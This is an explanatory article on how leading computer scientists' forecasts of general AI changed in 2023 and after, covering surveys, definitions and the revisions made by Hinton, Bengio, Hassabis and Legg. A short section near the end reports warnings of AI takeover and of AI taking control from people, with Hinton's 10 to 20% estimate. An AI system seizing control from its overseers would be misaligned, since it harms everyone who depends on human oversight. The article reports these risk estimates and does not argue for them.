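# General AI as judged by leading computer scientists in 2023, and how changes in expert opinion are measured

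## What the forecasts are about and how they are stated

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do. Computer scientists have been predicting when it will arrive since the field began in the 1950s, and have usually said it was a few decades away. In 2023, several of the best-known people in the field said publicly that it could come much sooner than they had thought. Others of equal standing saw no reason to change their minds.

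Expert opinion has to be pieced together from individual scientists' interviews and essays, surveys of hundreds or thousands of researchers, panels of selected forecasters, and websites where anyone can enter a probability. These forecasts cover different events and are stated in different forms, so two dates that look comparable often are not.

### What happened in 2022 and 2023

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in conversation. OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a research preview and warned that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". On 14 March 2023 the company announced a stronger model, GPT-4. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) states that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind the original ChatGPT,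 scored in about the bottom 10%. The company still considered GPT-4 less capable than humans in many real-world situations.

Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, arguing that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. On 30 May, the signatories of a second statement, one sentence long, called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, among the signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic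 also signed, but no leader from Meta did.

Neither letter contains a date for general AI. A signature is evidence that someone worries about the technology, but people can worry about something they expect to be 50 years away. Dates came from interviews and from a survey that autumn by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The survey drew 2,778 AI researchers and was the largest of its kind up to then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the two chatbot launches and the two letters as part of the background to those researchers' answers.

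### General AI, HLMI and FAOL

There is no agreed threshold for general AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, collects eight definitions. OpenAI's charter defines general AI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Another group of researchers compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

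A survey needs one fixed wording for what it asks experts to forecast. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) chose the term "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, because they wanted a phrase not already associated with any camp in the field. They defined it as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts later used the same term for something much harder, the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition covers every task rather than most professions, and it requires machines to outperform human workers at lower cost rather than just match a typical human. A third team reworded the definition for a survey in 2019, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that much of the team's data therefore does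 not allow direct comparison.

AI Impacts asked other respondents in the same surveys about "full automation of labor" (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. The HLMI and FAOL questions both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Hospitals could therefore keep employing surgeons for decades after FAOL, even though someone could build a machine that did the job better and more cheaply. Respondents also had to disregard anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

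That instruction is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's text, and Grace and colleagues think some of their respondents may have made the same mistake. In every AI Impacts survey, respondents have put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, even though the definitions suggest the two events should be close together, since an occupation is either one large task or a set of smaller ones.

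Whether a system fulfils a forecast can depend on how the forecast is worded. For example, a company might build a program that can do any job a person can do through a computer, about as well as an average professional. It could keep accounts, draft contracts and write software, but without a body it could not wire a house.

- By the phrase in OpenAI's charter it may well be general AI, if desk work makes up most of what the economy pays for.
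- By Müller and Bostrom's definition the answer depends on how one counts. "Most professions" could mean most job titles or the jobs that most people hold, and the two authors conceded afterwards that they should have said which.
- By the AI Impacts definitions it is neither HLMI nor FAOL. A single electrician is enough to rule it out, and it is only average at the desk work anyway.

Two scientists who expected exactly this program in exactly the same year could therefore give very different dates for "general AI".

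Forecasts can also differ in whether they refer to when a machine will exist or when it will have changed the economy. American factories saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they first adopted it, as Sarma and colleagues point out, although software spreads far faster than wiring. A computer scientist who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045 may be forecasting different stages of the same development, so both could be right.

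### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast includes an event, a date, a probability and the conditions the forecaster assumes. Müller and Bostrom defined the event as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and asked for the years by which the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

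The condition can change a forecast, because someone who expects a major war in the 2030s can ignore that possibility if the question includes the condition but has to account for it otherwise. AI Impacts included the same condition in its HLMI question but not in its FAOL question, which is one possible reason for the gap between the two answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a recent example of a well-specified event. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The median expert gave a 50% probability of 2030 or earlier. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments, and 2037 among the public. The 80% is the success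 rate a model must reach, and the 50% is the forecaster's probability that a model will reach it by the given year. Because METR publishes its measurements, anyone can check later whether the event has happened.

Public statements are seldom this precise. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CBS News in March 2023 that general purpose AI "may be 20 years or less" away, in a story carried by News On 6 (2023), *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI*. That puts the outer limit at 2043, but he did not define "general purpose AI", attach conditions such as continued funding or no government intervention, or give a probability more specific than "may be".

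The missing probability matters most, and some rough arithmetic shows why. Assume that the chance of arrival is the same in every year.

| What "20 years or less" might mean | Chance in each year | Year by which the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 90% likely by 2043 | about 11% | 2029 |
| 50% likely by 2043 | about 3.4% | 2043 |
| 10% likely by 2043 | about 0.5% | after 2150 |

The words fit all three readings. An answer in a television interview can show which way someone's opinion has moved, but it cannot give a figure to compare with a survey's 50% date.

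### Probability curves and even-odds dates

Forecasters can give more than a single date and probability by drawing a curve that shows, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Statisticians call this curve a cumulative distribution and write it F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the unknown year of arrival. The curve never falls, since an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. It need not reach 100%, because a forecaster may think the event might never happen. The year in which the curve crosses 50% is the even-odds date, and the time from the forecast to that date is the remaining time.

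Each respondent in the AI Impacts surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to them. They then average all respondents' probabilities for each year to get one forecast for the whole group.

Averaging hides something. Take two panels of two people each, with invented numbers:

| | By 2030 | By 2045 | By 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, both members | 10% | 50% | 90% |
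| Panel B, Anna | 20% | 98% | 100% |
| Panel B, Ben | 0% | 2% | 80% |
| Average of either panel | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The combined forecasts in panels A and B are identical, with an even-odds date of 2045. In panel A, both people are unsure and agree with each other. In panel B, Anna is almost certain that the event will have happened by 2045, and Ben is almost certain that it will not. "Experts expect it around 2045" would be a fair summary of panel A, but it doesn't describe either person's view in panel B.

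Real surveys contain both kinds of spread. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the individual answers from 2023. The survey asked some respondents for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the same period Hinton used. The median answer was 30%, but 15% of these researchers said 4% or less, and another 15% said 75% or more. The combined curve for HLMI also spans many decades, passing 20% in 2031 and not reaching 80% until 2110. Adamczewski advises against summarising the survey by the year in which the probability reaches 50%, and prefers to give two points on the curve together with the range of opinion among respondents.

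The shaded band often drawn around such a curve is usually a confidence interval. It shows how precisely the survey estimates the average view, and it narrows as more people answer. Grace and colleagues warn that their band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample had grown, and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

### The starting point: Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012–13

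Polls on the question go back to the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build machines with adult human intelligence. 1% chose ten years, 17% chose twenty, and a quarter chose more than fifty. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said in more than 50 years and another 50 said never.

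Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, wanted a broader and more systematic survey. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent a short online questionnaire to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They received 170 responses to 549 invitations. A person who belonged to two of the groups counted in both.

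| Group | Responses | Response rate | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| General AI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are medians. Müller and Bostrom give a range of 2040 to 2050 for the even-odds date because the groups differed. People from the general AI conferences supplied 42% of all responses and expected the fastest progress, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. For a reader who wants the view of established technical researchers, 2050 is the better figure, though it rests on just 29 of the most cited authors and 26 Greek researchers. The full range was roughly 27 to 37 years away at the time of the poll.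 Müller and Bostrom knew the old complaint that such predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead no matter when one asks.

The choice of average made a large difference. The mean of the 50% answers was 2081, four decades later than the median, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the mean. Respondents could also tick "never", which seven did for the 50% question and 28 for the 90% question. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of both averages, which can only have made the reported dates earlier.

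The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI research, declined to take part, writing that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". If sceptics in general declined, the results would lean towards early dates, a distortion known as participation bias. To test for it, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, which produced three more answers. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues had, so there was no sign of hidden sceptics, but three answers are too few to show whether the results were biased.

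The poll is the natural baseline for later surveys, but it asked about a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts used a stricter definition of HLMI in its first survey, in 2016, and the combined even-odds date was 2061. The shift from the poll's 2040–2050 to this later date is no evidence that experts had become more doubtful, because a researcher could have given both answers without changing their mind.

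## How Geoffrey Hinton shortened his forecast in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton has worked since 1972 on neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections. He shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, who also shortened his forecast in 2023, and Yann LeCun, who did not. Between March 2023 and November 2026, Hinton estimated at least eight times how many years it would take to reach human-level or superhuman AI. He used different names for this milestone and gave varying descriptions of what he used to believe.

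### The statements of 2023

In March 2023, Hinton told CBS that he had shortened his forecast for general-purpose AI to "20 years or less". Until recently, he said, he had expected it in 20 to 50 years. The University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023) gives the same figures. When the interviewer, Brook Silva-Braga, asked whether five years was a silly idea, Hinton would not completely rule it out, although a few years earlier he would have said "no way".

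On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had resigned from Google. He said on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told the newspaper he had once thought AI "smarter than people" was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that", but did not say how many years away he now thought it was. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* both quote his earlier estimate. In an *MIT Technology Review* interview published on 2 May and quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would be more intelligent than people, and that they were now "very close" to it.

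On 3 May, a Twitter user asked Hinton how soon AI would be smarter than a human, noting that he had originally said 30 to 50 years. Hinton replied that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence", and that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people. Later reports, such as Analytics India Magazine's, often present the two forecasts together, but Hinton gave them in separate statements two days apart.

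In October he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us".

| Date | Outlet | Event | Earlier estimate | New estimate | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | General-purpose AI | 20 to 50 years | 20 years or less | "Might be"; five years not ruled out |
| 1 May 2023 | *New York Times* | AI smarter than people | 30 to 50 years or longer | No number | None |
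| 2 May 2023 | *MIT Technology Review* | Machines more intelligent than people | No number | "Very close" | None |
| 3 May 2023 | Twitter | Digital intelligence overtaking people | 30 to 50 years (the questioner's figure) | 5 to 20 years | "Without much confidence" |
| October 2023 | CBS, *60 Minutes* | AI that reasons better than people | No number | 5 years | "May well" |

Between March and May, Hinton went from forecasting "general-purpose AI" to forecasting AI that is smarter than people. The second is harder to achieve on most definitions, since a machine could do a wide range of work at an average person's level without being smarter than anyone. Hinton kept 20 years as the outer limit for both, so on a strict reading he shortened his forecast twice within six weeks. More probably, he uses the two phrases for the same thing. In August 2025, CNN's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only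 way humanity can survive* quoted him giving the same two ranges for AGI, 30 to 50 years before and 5 to 20 years now.

His earlier view is less certain, because all these descriptions of it are recollections from 2023 or later. The lower end of his earlier estimate was 20 years on CBS and 30 years in the *New York Times*. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* summarised the newspaper interview as "up to 50 years", which turns an open-ended estimate into a maximum. Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton for the *New Yorker*, said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that people in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s expected AI to need perhaps 50 years to get where it was in 2023, and that Hinton thought perhaps 100. Hinton could have held all these views at different times, but the size of the change depends on which one is the starting point. The earlier and later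 ranges given on CBS meet at 20 years, while a ten-year gap separates "30 to 50" from "5 to 20".

Many readers also overlooked Hinton's doubts. An essay in The Algorithmic Bridge complained that people were discussing how afraid he was and how many experts agreed with him, but not how confident he was that his fears would come true.

### Why he changed his mind

Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain, MIT Sloan reported from a conference where he spoke in May 2023. That belief implies a long wait before machines match the brain. If the brain learns by a better method that nobody has found, machines may not catch up until someone finds it, and nobody can predict when that will happen. But if the existing method is as good as the brain's, engineers may be able to close much of the gap by continuing to build larger networks and train them on more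 data.

Hinton said on *60 Minutes* that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knew far more than any person. This suggested to him that chatbots had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

Hinton also thought GPT-4 understood what it knew, and he gave it a puzzle to show this. A house has white, blue and yellow rooms, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that only the blue rooms needed repainting, and that painting the yellow ones would waste resources.

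In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Gary Marcus annotated the transcript with objections. Marcus, who had argued with Hinton about neural networks for thirty years, thought it was a mistake to compare connections in the brain directly with those in chatbots. The brain has more than a thousand types of neuron, and it matters which types a connection joins, but chatbots have nothing equivalent. He also considered chatbots' knowledge unreliable, since a model could learn that Tom Cruise was Mary Pfeiffer's son and still fail to infer that she was his mother. He argued that one solved puzzle proved little when the programme left out the puzzles that such models failed.

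A simpler reply is that a chatbot has read far more than any person. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about three billion words in seventy years. Marcus notes that chatbots learn from something close to the entire internet. They could know more than people just because they have read more, even if their way of learning were worse. A fair test would compare what each learns from the same amount of material. People do well by that measure, since children learn to talk from far fewer words than a chatbot needs.

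This reply weakens the claim that chatbots learn better, but it doesn't explain how so much knowledge fits into a hundredth of the connections. It also may not matter much for the forecast, because a machine that learns inefficiently can still overtake people if it has enough data.

Hinton told the BBC in May 2023 that digital copies of a network are like 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He explained to Rothman how this works. Engineers make many identical copies of a network and give each one different data. Each copy calculates how the strengths of its connections, called weights, should change, and the copies then exchange those changes. In the simplest version, if copy *i* calculates a change gᵢ, every copy applies the average, (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N. All N copies then have the same weights again, and each has learned something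 from the data given to the others.

People cannot do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else. They have to use language, which is far slower. Rothman's example was having to write a 10,000-word article and hope that readers stayed awake. Hinton told Rothman that this difference and his new belief that digital intelligences "might already be as good as us" had made him speak out.

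Sharing between copies explains breadth of knowledge better than it explains intelligence. Copies can share only what at least one of them can learn, so if the training method cannot produce reliable reasoning, 10,000 copies will all have the same weakness. Engineers had also trained networks in parallel for years before 2023, so the technique was not new evidence. The chatbots of 2023 did not change their weights while talking to users, so what one copy picked up in a conversation reached the others only if the company later trained the model on it.

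**Backpropagation and the brain.** Hinton helped develop backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. For a chatbot it works roughly like this:

1. The network reads some text and predicts the next word.
2. The training program compares the prediction with the actual word and calculates an error, E.
3. Starting at the last layer and moving back to the first, the program calculates how much a small change in each weight w would raise or lower the error.
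4. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error: w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.

The program repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Neuroscientists have not established that the brain does anything similar, and for a long time Hinton assumed that whatever the brain does works better. He told the *New York Times* that his view changed in 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems using much more data. He said that what happens inside these systems is perhaps a lot better than what happens in the brain. On *60 Minutes* he still said only that they "may be" better at learning.

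Hinton's argument is weakest where he judges a network's learning method by its performance, which also depends on its data and size. Marcus argued that good predictions need not involve understanding, since a program with a big enough database could predict passably well by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came next, though he accepted that language models do more than look things up.

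By April 2025 Hinton could cite newer models that wrote out intermediate steps before answering. He told CBS that researchers who had said neural networks could not reason without a logical framework were "just utterly wrong". Marcus's examples from 2023 are weak evidence about these later models. The objection about data holds up better because it does not depend on any particular model's mistakes.

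### The forecast from 2024 to 2026

Hinton gave no probability for his 2023 ranges, but in his 2024 Romanes Lecture he said that AI would get smarter than people within 20 years "with a probability of 0.5", as Analytics India Magazine quotes him. He added that it would probably be much smarter within a hundred years. The 20-year forecast gives his clearest even-odds date, 2044. That date falls within the range from Müller and Bostrom's poll more than a decade earlier, although the poll asked about an easier target.

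His later ranges are easier to compare as calendar years:

| Statement | Event | Years ahead | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI overtaking people | 5 to 20 | 2028–2043 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligent AI | 4 to 19 | 2029–2044 |
| August 2025 | AGI | 5 to 20 | 2030–2045 |
| November 2026 | AI smarter than people | 3 to 10 | 2029–2036 |

Both ends of the range Hinton gave in April 2025, in another interview with Silva-Braga, were a year later than in May 2023, though PPC Land described the figure as a significant acceleration. He newly added that there was "a good chance" of superintelligence in ten years or less, meaning by 2035. If "a good chance" means at least 50%, his even-odds date was about nine years earlier than in the Romanes Lecture, but he didn't give a number. Four months later he again gave a range of 5 to 20 years.

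The range for November 2026 is a much bigger change. It comes from an interview on the American programme *Firing Line* that the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala reported in Hindi, so his exact words may have differed slightly. The upper limit matches what he said in English that week. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes him as having gone around saying that AI "might happen within 10 years". In fifteen months, the latest date in his range moved from 2045 to 2036.

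Hinton himself has warned against relying on predictions this far ahead. In a conversation quoted by Fortune, he told US senator Bernie Sanders that forecasting AI is like driving in fog. He said people can see clearly for a year or two but have no idea what will happen in ten years.

### Odds of catastrophe and time left to act

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He was describing the risk of people losing control, not forecasting when AI will become smarter than they are. Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, said that Christiano talked of things happening in the next 18 months and called the prospect "terrifying", but he did not adopt Christiano's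 figure as his own. In November 2026 the Danish newspaper B.T. attributed the three-year figure to a Nobel laureate, reporting that he was warning that AI would kill everyone in that time (Sanganee, 2026, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*).

Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe has changed much less than his forecast of when general AI will arrive. In March 2023 he declined to give a figure for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, joking that it was somewhere between 0 and 100%, and said only that it was "not inconceivable". By April 2025 he put the chance of AI taking control from people at 10 to 20%, calling this "just a wild guess". The Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika, reporting on an interview he gave to the *Guardian* in 2026, attributes to him an estimate of 10 to 20% for human extinction in the coming decades. The two estimates are for different events,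 because people could lose control of AI and survive.

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that Hinton's figure of 10 to 20% was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Huang is right that no study supports the figure, as Hinton had already admitted. Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists has come due, but Huang's complaint about wrong predictions doesn't apply to Hinton's dates for AI overtaking people, because the earliest range begins in 2028. Hinton replied that he was not predicting a particular event. He said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that he meant the number to convey that the danger is serious even if nobody knows exactly how serious.

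He has also estimated how long governments have to prepare. He addressed a briefing for American senators, which KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) dates to 16 September 2026. In a podcast interview on 6 October, he said there might be only one or two years left to put regulation and safety testing in place, if models keep improving quickly and AI begins to help develop its successors. That would be late 2027 or late 2028, shortly before 2029, the earliest year in his latest range for AI smarter than people. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he wants developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must do with a new medicine.

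## Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis and others who expected general AI sooner

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, gave the same range for human-level AI as Hinton, 5 to 20 years, but with far more confidence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also said that general AI might be close, though he said he had thought so since 2010. His co-founder Shane Legg has predicted almost the same date for it since 2009. Other researchers changed their minds without naming a date, or argued that general AI had already partly arrived.

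### Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years

In a June 2023 blog post on catastrophic AI risks, Bengio gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for "superhuman intelligence", which he defined as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. In August he gave the same range for human-level AI, with 90% confidence, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Between the two posts he testified to a US Senate subcommittee, and *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) gives a looser estimate.

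| 2023 | Event | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, blog | Superhuman AI | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years, 95% confidence |
| July, Senate | AI at or above human level on most cognitive tasks | A few decades to a century | A few years to a couple of decades |
| August, blog | Human-level AI | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years, 90% confidence |

Bengio used one range for both human-level and superhuman AI because he expected the second to follow almost automatically from the first. He accepted Hinton's argument that computers share what they learn far faster than people can, so a machine that worked on the same principles as human intelligence would soon surpass people.

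An even-odds date can be estimated from Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years by assuming that he thinks half the central estimate is about as likely as double. The central estimate is then √(5 × 20) = 10 years, or 2033. The same calculation for his earlier range of 20 to 100 years gives √(20 × 100) ≈ 45 years, or 2068. That fits what he told David Remnick in an interview for WNYC Studios, that most AI researchers had expected human-level intelligence in maybe 50 years. On this assumption, his new even-odds date is about 35 years earlier than his old one.

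Bengio's 95% confidence is harder to defend than his range of dates. It leaves at most a 5% chance that superhuman AI arrives after 2043 or never. Elsewhere in the June post, Bengio wrote that it "could also be decades" and that there might be a major obstacle nobody had yet seen. Someone who takes those possibilities seriously should probably give them more than a 5% chance.

In the same post, Bengio wrote a much more specific forecast for other experts to judge. The forecast is that, if regulation and society do not change in any relevant way, people will know within 10 years how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company could afford. He asked readers to supply the probability.

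Journalists sometimes overstated Bengio's forecast. TIME described his range of 5 to 20 years as an estimate for AI that outperforms humans "at all tasks", which is close to the AI Impacts definition of HLMI. Bengio had said "most cognitive tasks" in his Senate testimony, and the slides for his 2024 talk *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects* define general AI as human-level or better "on most tasks". In both the testimony and the version on his blog, he also attributed the shorter range to Hinton and LeCun, although LeCun did not shorten his own forecast.

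### What changed Bengio's mind

For almost a decade Bengio had tried to give neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, he looked for its failures and found some incoherent answers, which suggested to him that such reasoning was still far off. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. ChatGPT had largely mastered language and could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4 then reasoned better, and Bengio thought OpenAI had probably achieved this with more computing power and more or better data, without fundamentally changing the design.

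Bengio cut his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive from 50 years away to 20 at most. He had a good reason to revise it, because an earlier prediction had failed, but that accounts for only part of the change. He told Remnick that he and most colleagues had expected something like GPT-4 in 10 or 20 years. If it arrived that much early and the later steps still took as long as expected, human-level AI would be 30 or 40 years away.

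Bengio had other reasons to expect general AI sooner. He reasoned that if scale alone had improved models so much, minor changes to the algorithms might close the remaining gap in a few years. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he pointed to progress since 2019, when he said the most advanced model could not reliably count to ten. Companies were also investing billions of dollars. He had worked for over two years on a new method of training large networks that might supply the reasoning they lacked, and he told the senators that researchers could be close to a breakthrough.

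That last reason is hard for others to judge, since researchers are often hopeful about their own projects. Bengio considered the standard objection that a scientist who reaches the top of one mountain tends to find another behind it. He agreed that this happens, but replied that the danger is too great to count on it happening again. His reply is a good argument for taking precautions, but it gives no reason to think that no major obstacles remain.

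By January 2026 Bengio was describing a wider range of outcomes. According to Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026), they ranged from AI that performs most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology meets unseen limits.

### Hassabis and the plan of 2010

On 2 May 2023 Hassabis told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that general AI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", as Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*. He saw no reason for progress to slow and thought it might accelerate. *The Independent* described his estimate as far sooner than previous predictions and noted that many people thought the technology was decades away.

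Hassabis's 2023 forecast that general AI could arrive within a decade was early compared with other people's predictions, but perhaps not compared with his own. He founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he traces his forecast to that year, when Legg predicted that general AI would take 20 years. That gives 2030, well within the decade Hassabis mentioned.

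The founders did not always say this in public. In December 2016, Suleyman told a technology conference that general AI was at least a couple of decades away, which meant about 2036 or later. Android Authority reported this in *DeepMind CEO* (2016), which mistakenly gave him Hassabis's job title. The 2023 statement therefore appears to restate the original plan, and to be more optimistic than Suleyman's estimate. However, as with Hinton's earlier estimates, the claim that the timeline stayed the same relies partly on recollection.

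Hassabis did not define general AI at the conference, where he also spoke more loosely of "very capable, very general systems". His later remarks imply a demanding standard. According to The Decoder, he thought several major advances were still needed, including continuous learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency.

Since then Hassabis has narrowed the range. He gave five to 10 years in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), and again in January 2026, according to the listing for The Tech Download's *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely* (2026). By May 2026 he was telling a Stanford University audience that he expected general AI around 2030, plus or minus a year, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026). Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes the shorter forecast to his growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path. His forecast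 moved from 2031–2036 to 2029–2031 in about four months. The January range would have made the 2010 plan at least a year late, so "on track" fits his May forecast better than his January one.

### Legg's date of 2028

Legg made his forecast before DeepMind was founded. In December 2009, Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036, partly because he thought very fast computers would be commonplace by 2020. Two years later, Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving the prediction unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. He assumed that nothing like a nuclear war would intervene.

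People usually quote this as a 50% chance by 2028, which is nearly right. For a log-normal curve, if one counts years from the day of the forecast,

median = (peak × mean²)^(1/3).

Legg's curve peaks 13 years after the start of 2012 and has a mean of 16 years, so its median is about 14.9 years. The chance of general AI on his curve therefore reached 50% around the end of 2026.

In late 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still gave general AI a 50-50 chance by 2028, according to an article the Lifeboat Foundation reposted under the title *Google AI Chief Says There’s a 50% Chance We’ll Hit AGI*. Keeping that date made his forecast slightly more optimistic than the one he made in 2011. Each year that passes without general AI removes the early part of a forecast's probability curve, so the 50-50 date for what remains moves later. Legg's 2011 curve would have put that date at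 roughly 2029 by late 2023 and roughly 2030 by the end of 2025.

Legg may also have changed what he is forecasting. In 2011 he wrote about "human level AGI". According to Frontier Voices, a website that tracks statements by AI leaders, in December 2025 he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and thought it was probably about two years away. Minimal AGI is the lowest of three levels he now distinguishes. If it is easier to reach than what he meant in 2011, he may now expect the original target later than he did then.

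Legg is a useful comparison for Bengio. In 2009 their forecasts would have been decades apart, but by 2023 Bengio had revised his, and his new range included Legg's unchanged date.

### Researchers who gave no date

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, perhaps changed his view most sharply. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, gave confident answers to absurd questions, and he called it "cluelessly clueless". In a podcast interview about a year later, he said that he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, but that he no longer believed this and found the change traumatic. He gave no year or threshold and compared machines with the human mind as a whole, so his statement shows that he came to expect this sooner, but not by how much.

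In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research concluded that an early version of GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete form of general AI. Their tests included having it write programs, solve mathematical problems and draw a unicorn by writing code for a diagram.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" took its idea of intelligence from a statement that a group of psychologists signed in 1994, which includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. The paper defined general AI as having such abilities at or above human level. It acknowledged that GPT-4 planned badly and could not update itself from experience. "Sparks" is a fair word for what GPT-4 could do, but the model did not meet the paper's definition of general AI.

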